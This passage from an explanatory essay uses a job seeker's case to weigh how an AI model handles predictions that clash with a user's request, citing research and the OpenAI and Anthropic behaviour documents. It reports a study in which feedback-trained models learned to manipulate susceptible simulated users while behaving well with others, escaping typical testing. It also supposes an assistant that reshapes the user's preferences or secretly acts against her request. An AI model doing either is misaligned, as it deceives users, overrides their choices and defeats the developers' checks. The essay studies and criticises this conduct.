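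### Predictions that come true because someone made them

Marta's later values also depend partly on what the assistant tells and shows her. Most methods for training AI treat a person's preferences as fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Micah Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead models preferences that change over time, partly because of what the AI does, and compares eight definitions of what the AI should aim for. Each definition either risked rewarding the AI for influence the person wouldn't want or made the AI too cautious to be of much use.

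Marta's case shows why the problem is difficult. Suppose the best newspaper job the assistant can find is one she would rate 7 in two years. The assistant could instead spend three months showing her true stories about miserable reporters, until she lost interest in reporting and would rate a communications job 9. If the assistant aims for the highest later rating, showing her the stories is the better plan.

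Judging every result by Marta's present preferences would remove that incentive. But if a week in a newsroom taught her that she hates court reporting, the assistant would have to treat this discovery as a loss. The assistant could instead influence her only in ways that both the present and the later Marta would approve of. That is safe, but it might rule out telling her anything that could disappoint her.

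Training can produce this kind of influence without anybody intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found that some language models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them into giving good feedback. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else. A company could therefore test its assistant on typical users and miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiments don't show how common such manipulation is in real assistants.

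Influence also makes an assistant's accuracy hard to judge. Suppose it predicts that Marta will be happy in communications, searches only for communications jobs, and finds her one. She gets used to it and rates it 7. The prediction looks right, but nobody knows how she would have rated a reporting job. To test the assistant's predictions, its developers would need results from people whose requests it simply followed.

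### Five responses to an adverse prediction

An assistant that expects Marta to be less satisfied as a reporter has more options than obeying or disobeying:

| Response | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Comply silently | Sends thirty reporting vacancies and doesn't mention the records |
| Comply and disclose | Sends the vacancies with the ratings and hiring rates for both jobs |
| Recommend otherwise | Sends the vacancies but advises her to apply for communications jobs |
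| Change a default | Fills half the list with communications jobs unless she turns this off |
| Act against the request | Searches only for communications jobs, or applies for them in her name |

Complying without comment respects Marta's instruction and spares her an opinion she didn't ask for. It is the right response if she has said she only wants a search, or if she already knows the figures. Otherwise she may learn about the one-in-thirty hiring rate only after many rejections. If she then finds out that the assistant already had the figure, she could reasonably feel let down.

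Disclosure leaves the decision with her and gives her more to base it on. It still influences her, because the assistant chooses what to mention and how. "Reporters are less satisfied" sounds like a fact about the job, but it may reflect who becomes a reporter. The assistant should add that these people chose their jobs and may differ from her. It should also give the figures before she has spent weeks on applications, and not repeat them with every batch of vacancies, since that would pressure her without telling her anything new.

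Recommending an option goes further than mentioning it, because the assistant draws the conclusion as well as supplying the evidence. Mill would have had no objection, since he allowed arguing and persuading, and a recommendation treats Marta as someone who can hear an argument and reject it. But people often act on what a chatbot recommends even when the stakes are high, as most participants in the British trial did. The assistant therefore needs better evidence to recommend communications than to mention it. A raw difference of 1.2 points isn't enough, since it may be a selection effect.

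Marta can change a default the assistant sets for her, but many people never change defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies in *When and why defaults influence decisions* (2019) and found that defaults shifted choices by an average of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies. Marta would probably welcome a sensible default for something she left unsaid, such as how far she would commute. But filling half her list with communications jobs replaces a preference she did state. A separate, clearly labelled list below the reporting vacancies would give her the same options without making her undo anything.

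At best, acting against Marta's request makes her more satisfied later. But it takes the decision away from her, and if the assistant hides what it is doing, she can't correct it. Hospitals would also spend time interviewing someone who doesn't want to work for them. Once Marta finds out, she has good reason to check everything else the assistant does for her.

The better the evidence for a prediction is, the more likely it is to persuade Marta, so the assistant can usually show it to her instead of overriding her choice. If she still wants to be a reporter, she may know something that the records don't contain, or care about something other than satisfaction. She may also be giving too little weight to other people's experience, as people tend to do. In that case, respecting her decision will sometimes leave her less satisfied, and anyone who defends autonomy has to accept that.

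The exceptions are cases in which the user can't take in the evidence. If Marta has a row with her manager and tells the assistant at midnight to email her resignation, before she has another job, it could ask her to confirm in the morning. Feinberg accepted brief interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary. If she confirms, the assistant should send the email. A delay of a few hours does her little harm if the assistant has misjudged her, whereas she may be unable to take back a resignation.

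### The rules that developers have written

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values, with the first as the foundation: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. Instructions are usually the clearest signal of what people value.

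*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs, "risking paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences, or a chance to think more carefully, and it can raise these points. But even if it predicts that the user would change their mind after reflection, it must not act as though they already had. It should check with the user if it thinks they might not stand by a request on reflection, or might want an opportunity they haven't considered.

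These rules fit disclosure best. Communications work is an opportunity Marta may not have thought of, so the model should mention it and let her decide. The rule against treating predicted decisions as real ones applies even more strongly to outcome data, because a prediction that Marta would choose communications if she knew the figures is at least about her own choice, while the 7.1 measures other people's satisfaction.

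OpenAI also added guidance that a model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what a person intends and prefers, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz adds that the model shouldn't overgeneralise from this evidence or let it override the details of a request. So if Marta once said that she hates working late, the assistant could mark which reporting jobs involve evening meetings, but it shouldn't delete them.

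Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the model's judgement. It lists five things Claude should pay attention to when someone asks for help: the person's immediate desires, their deeper goals, the unstated standards an answer should meet, their autonomy, and their wellbeing. Autonomy includes a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a user wants Claude to fix a bug in a way it disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to do it the user's way.

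Another programming example fits Marta's case even better. A user who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By analogy, Claude should tell Marta about the ratings and the hiring rates but leave her search as it is. Askell and colleagues also warn against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell Claude to ask when a request is ambiguous.

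Anthropic wants Claude to give appropriate weight to a user's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic or dishonest. It notes that it is easy to build technology that serves people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. To avoid imposing its own idea of a good life, Claude can draw on what humanity has learned about being a good presence in someone's life, including that people find flattery corrosive and paternalism disrespectful. This also uses other people's experience, but to guide how Claude treats Marta, not to decide which job she should want.

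OpenAI and Anthropic would probably want much the same response to Marta, but by different reasoning. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an emphasis on character and virtue. OpenAI has a specific rule against acting on a predicted change of mind. Anthropic asks Claude to balance autonomy and wellbeing, which allows for unusual cases but makes Claude's behavior harder to predict. If Marta had told her assistant that she was deeply depressed and that isolation made it worse, a model balancing the two might press her harder about evening work.

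OpenAI's rule is clearer, but its examples may not help much with hard cases. One concerns an angry email that the user might regret sending, and most people would agree a warning is appropriate. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the values really conflict.

Written rules also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. Askell and colleagues likewise say that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to their document.

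Marta may also be using an assistant that a third company has built on one of these models. Both developers let such companies restrict what the model does. Askell and colleagues want Claude generally to follow a company's unusual instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them, but to give them less benefit of the doubt the more harm they could do. Suppose a job site tells its assistant to show only vacancies from employers who pay for advertising. Hospitals pay, but local newspapers can't afford to. Marta would ask for reporting jobs and see mostly communications jobs. To her, this would look the same as if the assistant had predicted what would make her happy.
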